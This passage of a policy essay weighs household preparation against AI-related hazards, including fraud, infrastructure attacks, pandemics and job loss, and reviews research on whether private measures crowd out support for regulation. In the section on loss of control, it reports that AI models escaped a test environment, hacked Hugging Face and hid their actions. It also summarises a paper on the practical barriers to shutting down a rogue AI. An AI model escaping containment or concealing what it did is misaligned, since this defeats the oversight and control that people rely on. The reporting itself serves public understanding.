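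The test used a company's office network rather than a power station, so it is only indirect evidence about blackouts. Separately, the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November 2026, warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* adds that the energy industry still relies on old systems that were not designed to be connected to the internet. Of the 337 incidents that needed the NCSC's help in the year to August 2026, 80 were nationally significant.

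Smaller disruptions have already happened. Engadget reported that an AI-powered hack took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. Bottled water would have been little help to someone who needed those services, but some cash might have helped. In the United States, a nationwide halt to flights left people sleeping in airports. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that a congressional official cited the halt while discussing AI threats, but that the transportation secretary blamed a badly configured router. Stranded passengers needed the same things whatever the cause, which illustrates the argument for all-hazards preparation.

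After the AISI test, Haigh's advice was entirely for organisations: fix flaws within hours, take systems that can't be monitored off the internet, and practise recovering from an attack. Households can't do any of this for their water company, and their supplies only make it easier to wait for service to return.

### Where only specific advice helps

Fraud has the best figures of the hazards that a kit doesn't cover. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI that year, with losses of nearly $893 million. That is about 4% of all the losses reported to the FBI, and an average of roughly $40,000 per complaint. The FBI thinks the true figures may be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. They could be, because victims often can't tell whether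 a fraudster used AI. The figures also don't show how much the same fraudsters would have stolen without AI.

A family password works only against someone imitating a relative or friend. The family should choose a word that a stranger couldn't guess from their social media, and agree on it in person, because a hacker who gets into an email account can read old messages. A caller who can't give the word might still be a real relative who is frightened and has forgotten it, so the person who answered should hang up and call that relative. The password works best as a quick check before calling back.

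Calling back on a known number protects against more kinds of fraud than a family password does. In 2025 Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors. *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026) put losses to fake businesses, often banks, at $1 billion and losses to fake officials at $920 million, together more than half the total. A family password would have prevented none of these losses, but someone who hung up and called their real bank might have avoided theirs.

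These two precautions are the best-known advice about AI fraud, but neither is much use against the costliest kind. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in losses that the FBI has linked to AI, iTnews reported. Many of these scams begin with a stranger who isn't impersonating a real person, so the victim has nobody to call to check. Victims may have weeks to decide, and they become more confident as a fake website shows their profits growing. Checking the firm against a regulator's register before sending any money would be more useful.

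Institutions can sometimes stop investment fraud while it is happening. Since 2024 the FBI has looked for people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam and told them so. It says it has notified more than 8,000 victims, and estimates that they would otherwise have lost over $500 million more, or about $60,000 each. These victims didn't have to recognise the fraud themselves. Banks also have a chance to intervene, because bank transfers account for the largest reported losses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

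The evidence on account takeover comes mostly from attacks on organisations. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes free tools that search for systems exposed to the internet and rapidly try lists of weak passwords. The NCSC has recorded several break-ins with such tools since September 2026. The tools use AI to exploit old weaknesses faster, so existing defences still work. If you use a different password for each account, a thief who steals one password can't use it to open your other accounts. A passkey, a login stored on your phone or computer, leaves no password to guess or type into a fake website. Norman also recommends keeping a copy of important documents and photographs offline.

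None of this protects data that somebody else holds. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Even strong customer passwords couldn't have stopped a thief who got into the bank's systems.

A generic kit covers part of what a household would need in a pandemic. Stored food lets people stay at home, but anyone who has to go out needs protection when sharing air with other people. Norman suggests buying a half-face respirator in advance, for roughly £20 to £40, because shops could sell out quickly once an outbreak began. It works only if it seals against the face, so the wearer has to practise checking the seal and should preferably be clean-shaven. Household members may also need different sizes. Public advice to buy a mask therefore needs to explain fit and sizing too.

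No known outbreak has come from AI-assisted work, so the evidence on AI and pandemics concerns what models can do and what people have tried to do with them. DSIT, the British science ministry, reports in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI models help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to misuse its models, including for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. A respirator protects its wearer whether a virus came from a laboratory or a market, so doubts about AI's role only slightly weaken the case for buying one.

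Job loss hardly resembles an emergency. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. That comparison can't rule out every other cause, and it is weak evidence about older workers. Savings help after any job loss, so saving is generic advice, like storing water. Retraining is riskier because people have to guess which skills AI won't soon have. A message such as "learn to use AI" does little to help a translator or an accounts clerk decide which skills to learn.

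### Where private action runs out

Loss of control over AI could cause anything from a few days of disruption to human extinction. No household can prepare for extinction, but Norman also gives a milder example, in which a rogue system disrupts the internet until somebody contains it. A household would experience this as another outage, and the supplies would help.

Something like the start of the milder scenario has already happened. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the internet. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* reports that about 700 AI agents then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test. Analysts disagreed sharply about whether such failures could lead to a catastrophe, and some thought the idea vague and far-fetched.

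*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that American officials could not lawfully cut the electricity to a dangerous AI system quickly. They would also have to find the computers it was running on, and on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent incidents when the grid connection failed. The most realistic way to force an unwilling company to act is through the courts. The paper also found that current proposals cover who should decide to stop a system but not how to stop it.

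Developers can't easily solve the problem alone either. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky advances, but Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes that a company that pauses on its own risks falling behind its competitors. Governments have begun to rehearse their response in simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

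### What a precaution is worth

Even advice that works may not be worth following. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. Everyone who follows the advice must make an effort, usually repeatedly, while only a few people fall victim in any year to the attack it guards against.

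Herley gave the example of an attack that affects 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. That averages six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than that to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

The amount of advice makes this worse. Elissa Redmiles and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (2020), collected 374 distinct pieces of advice and asked 1,586 users and 41 security professionals to assess them. Most users found most of the advice at least somewhat understandable and practical, but neither users nor professionals could prioritize it. The professionals considered 89% of the advice effective and, between them, placed 118 different actions among the top five things people should do. A checklist that adds AI precautions without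 removing anything makes it slightly harder to choose what to do first.

Recent fraud figures allow a rough version of Herley's calculation for AI. The FTC reports that people lost over $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025. The United States has about 130 million households, so the average loss was about $27 per household. A precaution that prevented every one of these frauds would be worth at most $27 a year to the average household. The last column converts such ceilings into time, valuing an hour at $20.

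| Reported losses in 2025 | Total | Average per household | Time worth spending each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All impostor scams (FTC) | $3.5 billion | $27 | 81 minutes |
| Impostor scams other than fake businesses and officials (FTC) | $1.58 billion | $12 | 36 minutes |
| All AI-related fraud (FBI) | $893 million | $6.90 | 21 minutes |
| AI-related fraud other than investment scams (FBI) | $261 million | $2 | 6 minutes |

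The two agencies' figures overlap, so the rows can't be added together.

Suppose a household calls back after four unexpected requests for money a year, spending five minutes each time. That time is worth about $7, so the habit pays for itself if it prevents a quarter of the losses to impostors. General vigilance costs much more. Spending one minute a day checking messages takes about six hours a year, worth more than $120, which is over four times what the household could save if the checking prevented every impostor scam. On these figures, most people who ignore a general instruction to stay vigilant are probably right to do so.

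A family password is less clearly worthwhile than its popularity suggests. A ten-minute conversation among three people takes half an hour of their time, worth $10, or $2 a year if they remember the word for five years. If every household had a password, passwords would have to prevent $260 million in losses a year to justify that cost, almost exactly the total for AI-related fraud other than investment scams. Passwords also work against fraudsters who imitate relatives without AI, which adds to their benefit, but the impostor losses left after excluding fake businesses and officials include romance scams, which a password can't stop.

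Higher loss figures would change these answers. The FTC's Lois Greisman said reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones, according to The Spokesman-Review. If victims report only a tenth of their losses, every ceiling in the table is ten times higher and the password is clearly worthwhile. Losses to impostors also rose by nearly 20% in 2025, and those figures predate the models in the AISI test. Haigh told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and households have reason to treat this calculation the same way.

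Losses also vary widely around the average. Most people who reported an impostor scam lost nothing, while a few lost most of their savings. Losing $40,000 harms most families more than a thousand times as much as losing $40, which is why people buy insurance even though it costs more than it pays out on average. The calculation therefore undervalues precautions for someone with savings to lose and nobody to consult about a strange call.

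Past losses are no guide to rare and severe events. Britain has never had a national power failure, so under Herley's method, preparing for one would be worth nothing. A household has to estimate instead how much its supplies would be worth if the event happened. A £30 kit with a 5% chance of being needed before its contents expire is worth buying if it would be worth at least £600 in the emergency. If the chance is 1%, it would have to be worth £3,000. A family with a baby might well value drinking water that highly after two days without running water, while a couple who could drive to relatives might not. Nobody knows the probability of an AI-assisted attack, but kits also help in ordinary storms and power cuts, which makes them easier to justify buying.

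Norman's whole programme must bring a much larger benefit to be worthwhile. If "perhaps a week" means 40 hours at £15 an hour, and "a few hundred pounds" means £300, the programme costs £900. With a 1% chance of a disaster in which the preparations matter, they would have to be worth at least £90,000 in that disaster. They could be worth that if the respirator kept someone alive through a deadly pandemic, but not if the supplies only spared a family a few uncomfortable days.

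## Who is made responsible, and who can afford to prepare

A household may be right to spend £30 on a kit and still fairly complain that someone else should have made it unnecessary. If a water company doesn't fix old flaws in its computers and attackers use AI to exploit them, the customers pay for the bottled water. Critics call this *responsibilisation*, which means shifting a task from the state or companies to individuals and then holding those individuals responsible for it.

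The charge is partly that telling households to prepare is unfair, because they have to pay for what was someone else's responsibility and get blamed if they didn't prepare. It is also a prediction that people who are busy stocking up at home will press less hard for regulation or a sturdier grid. Experiments can test that prediction, but they can't settle what is fair.

### Where the charge comes from

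The term became established in criminology. In 1996 the sociologist David Garland wrote of a "responsibilization strategy" in which the British state, unable to control crime through policing alone, urged householders and businesses to prevent it themselves. Writers in this tradition drew on Michel Foucault's idea that governments rule partly by getting people to manage their own conduct. Disaster researchers raised a similar concern with a different argument. Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner argued in 1976 that a storm or an earthquake becomes a disaster because people are vulnerable to it, and that their vulnerability depends heavily on social and economic conditions. If so, advice to store supplies leaves much of the cause unaddressed.

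In the best-known recent version of this argument, *The i-frame and the s-frame*, the behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2023) concluded that they had been mistaken to spend about twenty years trying to change what individuals do. Their "i-frame" treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, and their "s-frame" treats it as a matter of rules and institutions. A message asking people to store water belongs to the i-frame, and a law requiring water companies to fix security flaws belongs to the s-frame. *The I-frame vs. S-frame* (Andreas and Jabakhanji, 2023) blames the focus on individuals on neoliberalism, the political outlook that prefers markets and private choice to state action.

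Chater and Loewenstein argue, in part, that individual measures achieve little. They cite an analysis of 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", which try to change behaviour with prompts instead of rules. The trials covered 23 million people and had an average effect of 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges reported in academic journals.

Their more serious claim is that individual measures reduce support for systemic ones. People tend to treat responsibility as a fixed sum, so the more they assign to one party, the less they assign to others. Taking one step against a danger can also reduce the fear that would have led people to demand more. Elke Weber found that American farmers who had adapted their methods to climate change were less supportive of government climate policy. Like a household with an emergency kit, those farmers had protected themselves without reducing the danger.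 But farmers who dislike government may also be the ones who prefer to adapt on their own, so the finding doesn't show that adapting lowered their support.

Chater and Loewenstein add that companies have promoted the individual view to avoid regulation. An extract from their later book, which Science Friday published as *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, gives the personal carbon footprint as an example. This part of the argument doesn't fit AI preparedness well so far, because the checklists come from governments and a few independent writers, not from AI developers. It would fit better if a company lobbying against safety rules began to publish its own checklists.

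### The commentators who disagreed

The journal printed replies from other researchers alongside Chater and Loewenstein's article, and some were scathing. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has worked on more than 2,000 American regulations, called the crowd-out effect "nonexistent". He knew of no case in which a measure aimed at individuals had stopped a systemic one, and thought individual measures were more likely to alert officials to a problem. His experience is useful evidence, but only about proposals that reached the government. If crowding out works by weakening public demand, some proposals would never reach it.

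Richard Thaler, the economist who wrote *Nudge* with Sunstein, complained that the article contained no compelling examples. He also pointed out that nudge units can test only what they have permission to try. A unit that runs a leaflet campaign may have no power to impose a carbon tax, so its choice of leaflets doesn't show that anyone has overlooked taxes.

The philosopher Joseph Heath argued that a liberal state has good reason to hesitate before forcing people to do things for their own benefit, such as eating less, but no such reason to tolerate pollution, which harms others. By the same reasoning, a government should advise families to store water rather than compel them, but it can compel a water company to secure its network. A campaign that only advised both would treat the company's duty as optional.

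Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist, agreed with much of the article but thought people also need skills of their own, because regulation lags behind technology. A digital platform, for example, can change its algorithms overnight. This lag is the strongest argument for hazard-specific advice about AI. A parent who knows to call back on a known number has some protection from cloned voices today, whatever the law says about them next year. Chater and Loewenstein, in their response, *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), doubted that teaching such skills would do much, since targeted education seldom changes behaviour. They may be too pessimistic about fraud, since players of the Indian scam game were still better at recognising scams three weeks later.

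Sunstein had also called their account of corporate influence a conspiracy theory. They answered that companies don't need to plot together, because each can lobby and advertise in its own interest and the result will look coordinated.

### Do private measures weaken support for public ones?

The argument relies most on experiments that Loewenstein and two colleagues published in 2019. The researchers told Americans about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "green default", which would enrol households in a renewable-energy plan unless they opted out. Some people could vote only on the tax, while others could choose the tax, the green default, both or neither.

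| Experiment | Support for the tax alone | Support when a private measure was also available |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, green default | 70% | 55% |
| Second, green default | 72% | 63% (not significant) |
| Second, tax described as more painful | 46% | 38% (not significant) |
| Third, green default | 45% | 26% |
| Third, default for pension saving instead | 44% | 44% |

The last row rules out a simple dislike of adopting two policies at once, because people became less keen on the tax only when the other measure seemed to deal with the same problem. The effect also appeared among graduates of a public policy school, about half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Among those asked about the green default first, 59% supported the tax, compared with 76% of those asked about the tax first. Across the environmental experiments, the pooled effect was d = 0.30, about the same as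 the average effect of a fear appeal.

In the final experiment, support for the tax was 70% when it came first and 60% when the green default came first. When the researchers explained that the default would do little to reduce total emissions, support for the tax was 72%, and about four in five people still wanted the default. Much of the crowding out therefore seems to come from a mistaken hope that the default will be enough.

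These people chose between policies on a screen and hadn't done anything themselves. Seth Werfel came closer to real behaviour in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, Japan asked households to save energy. Werfel randomly chose some survey respondents to report what they had done, and they were then less supportive of a carbon tax than those who hadn't reported anything. Those who reported more actions were especially unsupportive. Werfel told Stanford News (2017) that people of all political views who felt they had done enough thought the government shouldn't make them do more.

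Both groups had lived through the same energy-saving drive, so Werfel's result shows the effect of being reminded of one's efforts rather than of making them. But the reminder was a checklist, and preparedness campaigns also hand out checklists. Although people may be pleased by how many energy-saving habits they can tick, an emergency kit list could have the opposite effect, since most British households would find that they had too little water.

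In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with 1,800 people on climate change, retirement saving and public health. People who read about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, were more likely to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem than people who read about taxes and mandates. They were also more likely to donate to a group that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform. Critics of preparedness campaigns fear this effect, but it is unclear from the comparison whether reading about campaigns turned people's attention to individuals, reading about taxes and mandates turned it to institutions, or both.

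### What the wider evidence shows

Pooled results are much less alarming. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 effects from experiments and similar studies in which people took up one environmentally friendly behaviour. The average effect on support for environmental policy was −0.01. Chater and Loewenstein cite this as evidence that the effect is negative, though small. An effect of that size would leave 49.6% of people above the comparison group's average instead of 50%. That is no reason for politicians to worry, unless the average combines substantial drops in support in some situations with rises in others.

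The same analysis found that people who took one step had slightly stronger intentions to take another (0.17), but were no more likely to do so (−0.03). Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *More green than gray?*, updated those two estimates using 38 studies and 26,613 people and put the effect on behaviour at 0.01. They didn't examine policy support separately. Their result gives little reason to expect that a household which stores water will go on to agree a family password without further prompting.

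Later experiments have produced conflicting results. In New Zealand, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) found that prompting people in the agricultural sector to think about low-cost ways to cut emissions made them less supportive of national climate policy. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect in Iran or Australia. In its larger experiment, 624 Australians either assessed eight individual measures, assessed eight systemic ones, or took a science quiz. The three groups then showed similar support for climate policy and assigned similar responsibility to government.

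With roughly 200 people per group, that experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as 0.30 but could easily have missed one of 0.10. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that the earlier team's method may explain the difference. Hagmann's participants had to propose policies before they assigned responsibility, which may have kept their attention on the kind of policy they had just read about.

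In the Iranian and Australian student samples, people who thought individual action more effective tended to support climate policy more but assign less of the responsibility to government. A preparedness campaign might likewise leave support for new rules intact while changing whom people blame when something goes wrong. Polls that measure only support for regulation would not detect that change.

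On balance, crowding out happens in some settings but is small or absent in most. It seems most likely when a private measure looks like an easy substitute for a public one. Household preparation for an AI-assisted blackout isn't much of a substitute, because stored water does nothing to stop the attack. Saving energy at home does reduce emissions a little, so people who do it can more reasonably feel they have contributed. Weber's findings on farmers are the main reason not to dismiss the worry altogether.

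All of this evidence concerns climate change, pensions or health. None of the experiments with AI messages described earlier gave people a household precaution and then measured their support for regulating AI, so they can't show whether adopting a family password makes people less supportive of rules for voice-cloning companies. This effect may be most worth watching for in messages about jobs, because many people in focus groups already thought it was up to them to retrain, even though no campaign had told them so.

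Drawing on the climate findings, Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, advises campaigners to ask for a few specific actions that make a real difference, be honest about how much those actions achieve, and explain how they relate to public policy and serve the same goal. People are more willing to act when they believe that an action works (response efficacy), and a preparedness message can preserve that belief while being honest about the action's limits. For example, a leaflet can say that stored water works very well for a family whose taps have failed, but won't make the taps any less likely to fail.

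### Whom the public holds responsible

If campaigns have been shifting responsibility to individuals, the British public hasn't accepted this. In the Cabinet Office's spring 2026 survey, people rated how much responsibility several parties should each have for preparing for emergencies in their area.

| Who should prepare | Full or large responsibility |
|---|---|
| UK Government | 82% |
| Local council | 66% |
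| Respondents themselves | 31% |
| Charities and community groups | 26% |

People could assign a large share of the responsibility to more than one party. 31% accepted a large share themselves, and about another third accepted a moderate one. So most people think they have some part to play, but put the government first. Only 14% believed the UK as a whole was largely or totally prepared, and the proportion who thought it wasn't prepared at all rose from 20% to 24% in a year.

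The share of respondents giving the UK Government full or large responsibility fell from 86% to 82% over the same year. The fall could be an early sign of responsibilisation, or of declining confidence that the government will do the job. "Be Ready" can't have caused it, because the campaign began five months after the survey closed.

The same respondents don't seem to resent advice. About 84% thought it important for the government to tell them what they could do at home, the same share that wanted it to publish its own plans. People apparently want this advice even though they expect the state to do most of the work.

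LBC's *Many families to find it difficult to stockpile for emergencies, poll finds* reports on a YouGov poll of just over 1,000 parents, taken after the launch. In the poll, 65% thought the government should be most responsible for making sure the country is prepared for food or water shortages. The question was about the whole country's readiness, which probably encouraged that answer, but 28% still chose individuals or families. The poll also found that 79% wanted a published plan for keeping food available in an emergency. It was commissioned by Parents for Future, a climate campaign that wants ministers to do more about food supplies.

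The two polls can't show whether the campaign changed anyone's mind, because the questions and the respondents differed. Neither covered AI companies. The Cabinet Office dropped utility providers from its list in 2026 to shorten the question, so its poll doesn't measure how much responsibility people now assign to the firms that an AI-assisted attack would most likely hit.

### Who can afford to prepare

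In the YouGov poll, 29% of parents said they would find it difficult to afford three days of food and bottled water. Among households with incomes under £25,000 a year, the figure was 45%. LBC also cites the government's latest food security assessment, in which nearly one household in ten was food insecure in 2025, and families that sometimes can't afford this week's meals won't set aside three days of food.

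Water is the smaller part of the expense. At the 40p a litre assumed earlier, nine litres each for a family of four would cost £14.40, and tap water in clean bottles costs almost nothing. But the 36 litres weigh 36 kilograms and need storage space. In the Cabinet Office survey, 29% of people said lack of money might stop them preparing further, 18% said lack of space and 11% lack of time. The survey also found that 20% had nobody they could stay with if they had to leave home, a problem that the items on a checklist can't solve.

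These barriers call for different remedies. A clearer leaflet would help the 23% who said they didn't know what to do. It won't help people who lack the space or money to prepare, and sending it to them implies that they have failed at something they couldn't do. A voucher, or a store of supplies in a local school, would help them more.

The cost also depends on the hazard. Calling back on a known number and agreeing on a family password are both free. About half of people said they had protected at least one important online account with a second login step, and money can't be what stops most of the others. So poor households can follow the specific advice about fraud more easily than they can put together the generic kit. Preparing for job loss is harder for them, because the main private precaution is savings, and the people who most need savings are the least able to build them. If a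 government told everyone to save for the arrival of AI, only better-off households could follow the advice.

### What can be said for asking households

The government replied that private preparation helps people who can't prepare. A spokesperson told LBC that when households follow the guidance, the emergency services can concentrate on those most in need. The spokesperson added that people can build up supplies slowly, many of the steps are free, and eligible households can join the Priority Services Register, which gives them priority with utility companies during an outage.

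Asking better-off households to prepare can be a way of sharing, because it can leave more emergency supplies for households that couldn't prepare. Suppose an attack cuts off the water to 1,000 homes, 100 of which couldn't have stored any, and tankers can supply 300 homes on the first day. If nobody has stored water and deliveries go out at random, about 30 of those 100 homes get some. If half of the other 900 homes have stored water and don't ask for more, about 55 of the 100 get some. If 700 of them do this, all 100 get water. The benefit disappears if the households with stored water ask for deliveries anyway.

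The same example shows the value of a good register. If the water company knew which 100 homes to visit first, all of them would get water even if nobody else had stored any. But the register generally covers needs such as age, illness and disability, so a healthy family that can't afford supplies may not be on it. Those who qualify have to know it exists and apply. In his commentary on Chater and Loewenstein, Sunstein describes how American officials automatically enrolled more than ten million poor children in free school meals. Where companies and health services could lawfully share the data, enrolling people in the register automatically would spare households from having to apply.

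In the Cabinet Office survey, 71% of people said they would volunteer to help their neighbourhood recover from an emergency. A campaign could draw on this goodwill by asking people to check on the person next door as well as their own supplies. Checking on a neighbour costs nothing and would also let neighbours see each other preparing.

This is a good defence of asking the public to prepare, but it doesn't answer the complaint that somebody should have kept the taps running. If each of Britain's roughly 28 million households bought a £30 kit, they would spend about £840 million in total, none of which would appear in a government department's budget or a water company's accounts. Kits also help in storms, so poor computer security wouldn't be to blame for all of that spending. But a minister who had to raise the money from taxes would probably look harder at whether some of it would be better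 spent on prevention.

### Would naming AI point to its developers?

A generic checklist gives readers nobody to hold responsible. "Emergencies can interrupt the services you rely on" makes an outage sound like a natural event. A warning that attackers can use AI to break into the grid implicates the attackers, the company that built their tools, and the company that was supposed to protect the network. Readers would probably then ask what those companies should have done.

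That is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. If people treat responsibility as a fixed sum, naming the attackers could lead them to blame the electricity company less. The word "AI" may also draw attention away from the developer, since "AI attacked the grid" doesn't name a company. The closest evidence is Hou's experiment, in which even a packet quoting Anthropic's own account of misbehaving models didn't make people rank developers as more responsible for an AI system's mistake. But that mistake was a chatbot's error, and people may judge a power cut differently.

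If a government wants readers to see who else is responsible, it would do better to tell them. The grid message could end like this:

> Your supplies will help you through a power cut, but they can't prevent one. Electricity companies must protect their networks, and AI developers must limit how attackers can use their models.

Telling people that others share the responsibility doesn't necessarily discourage them from acting. In three climate experiments published in 2016, stressing collective responsibility for the causes of climate change raised donations by about 50% among the general public. This result is only suggestive for preparedness, because donating to a climate group is different from storing water.

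The government would also need a law requiring these things, and somebody to check compliance, before it could honestly print in the first sentence that electricity companies and AI developers "must" do them.
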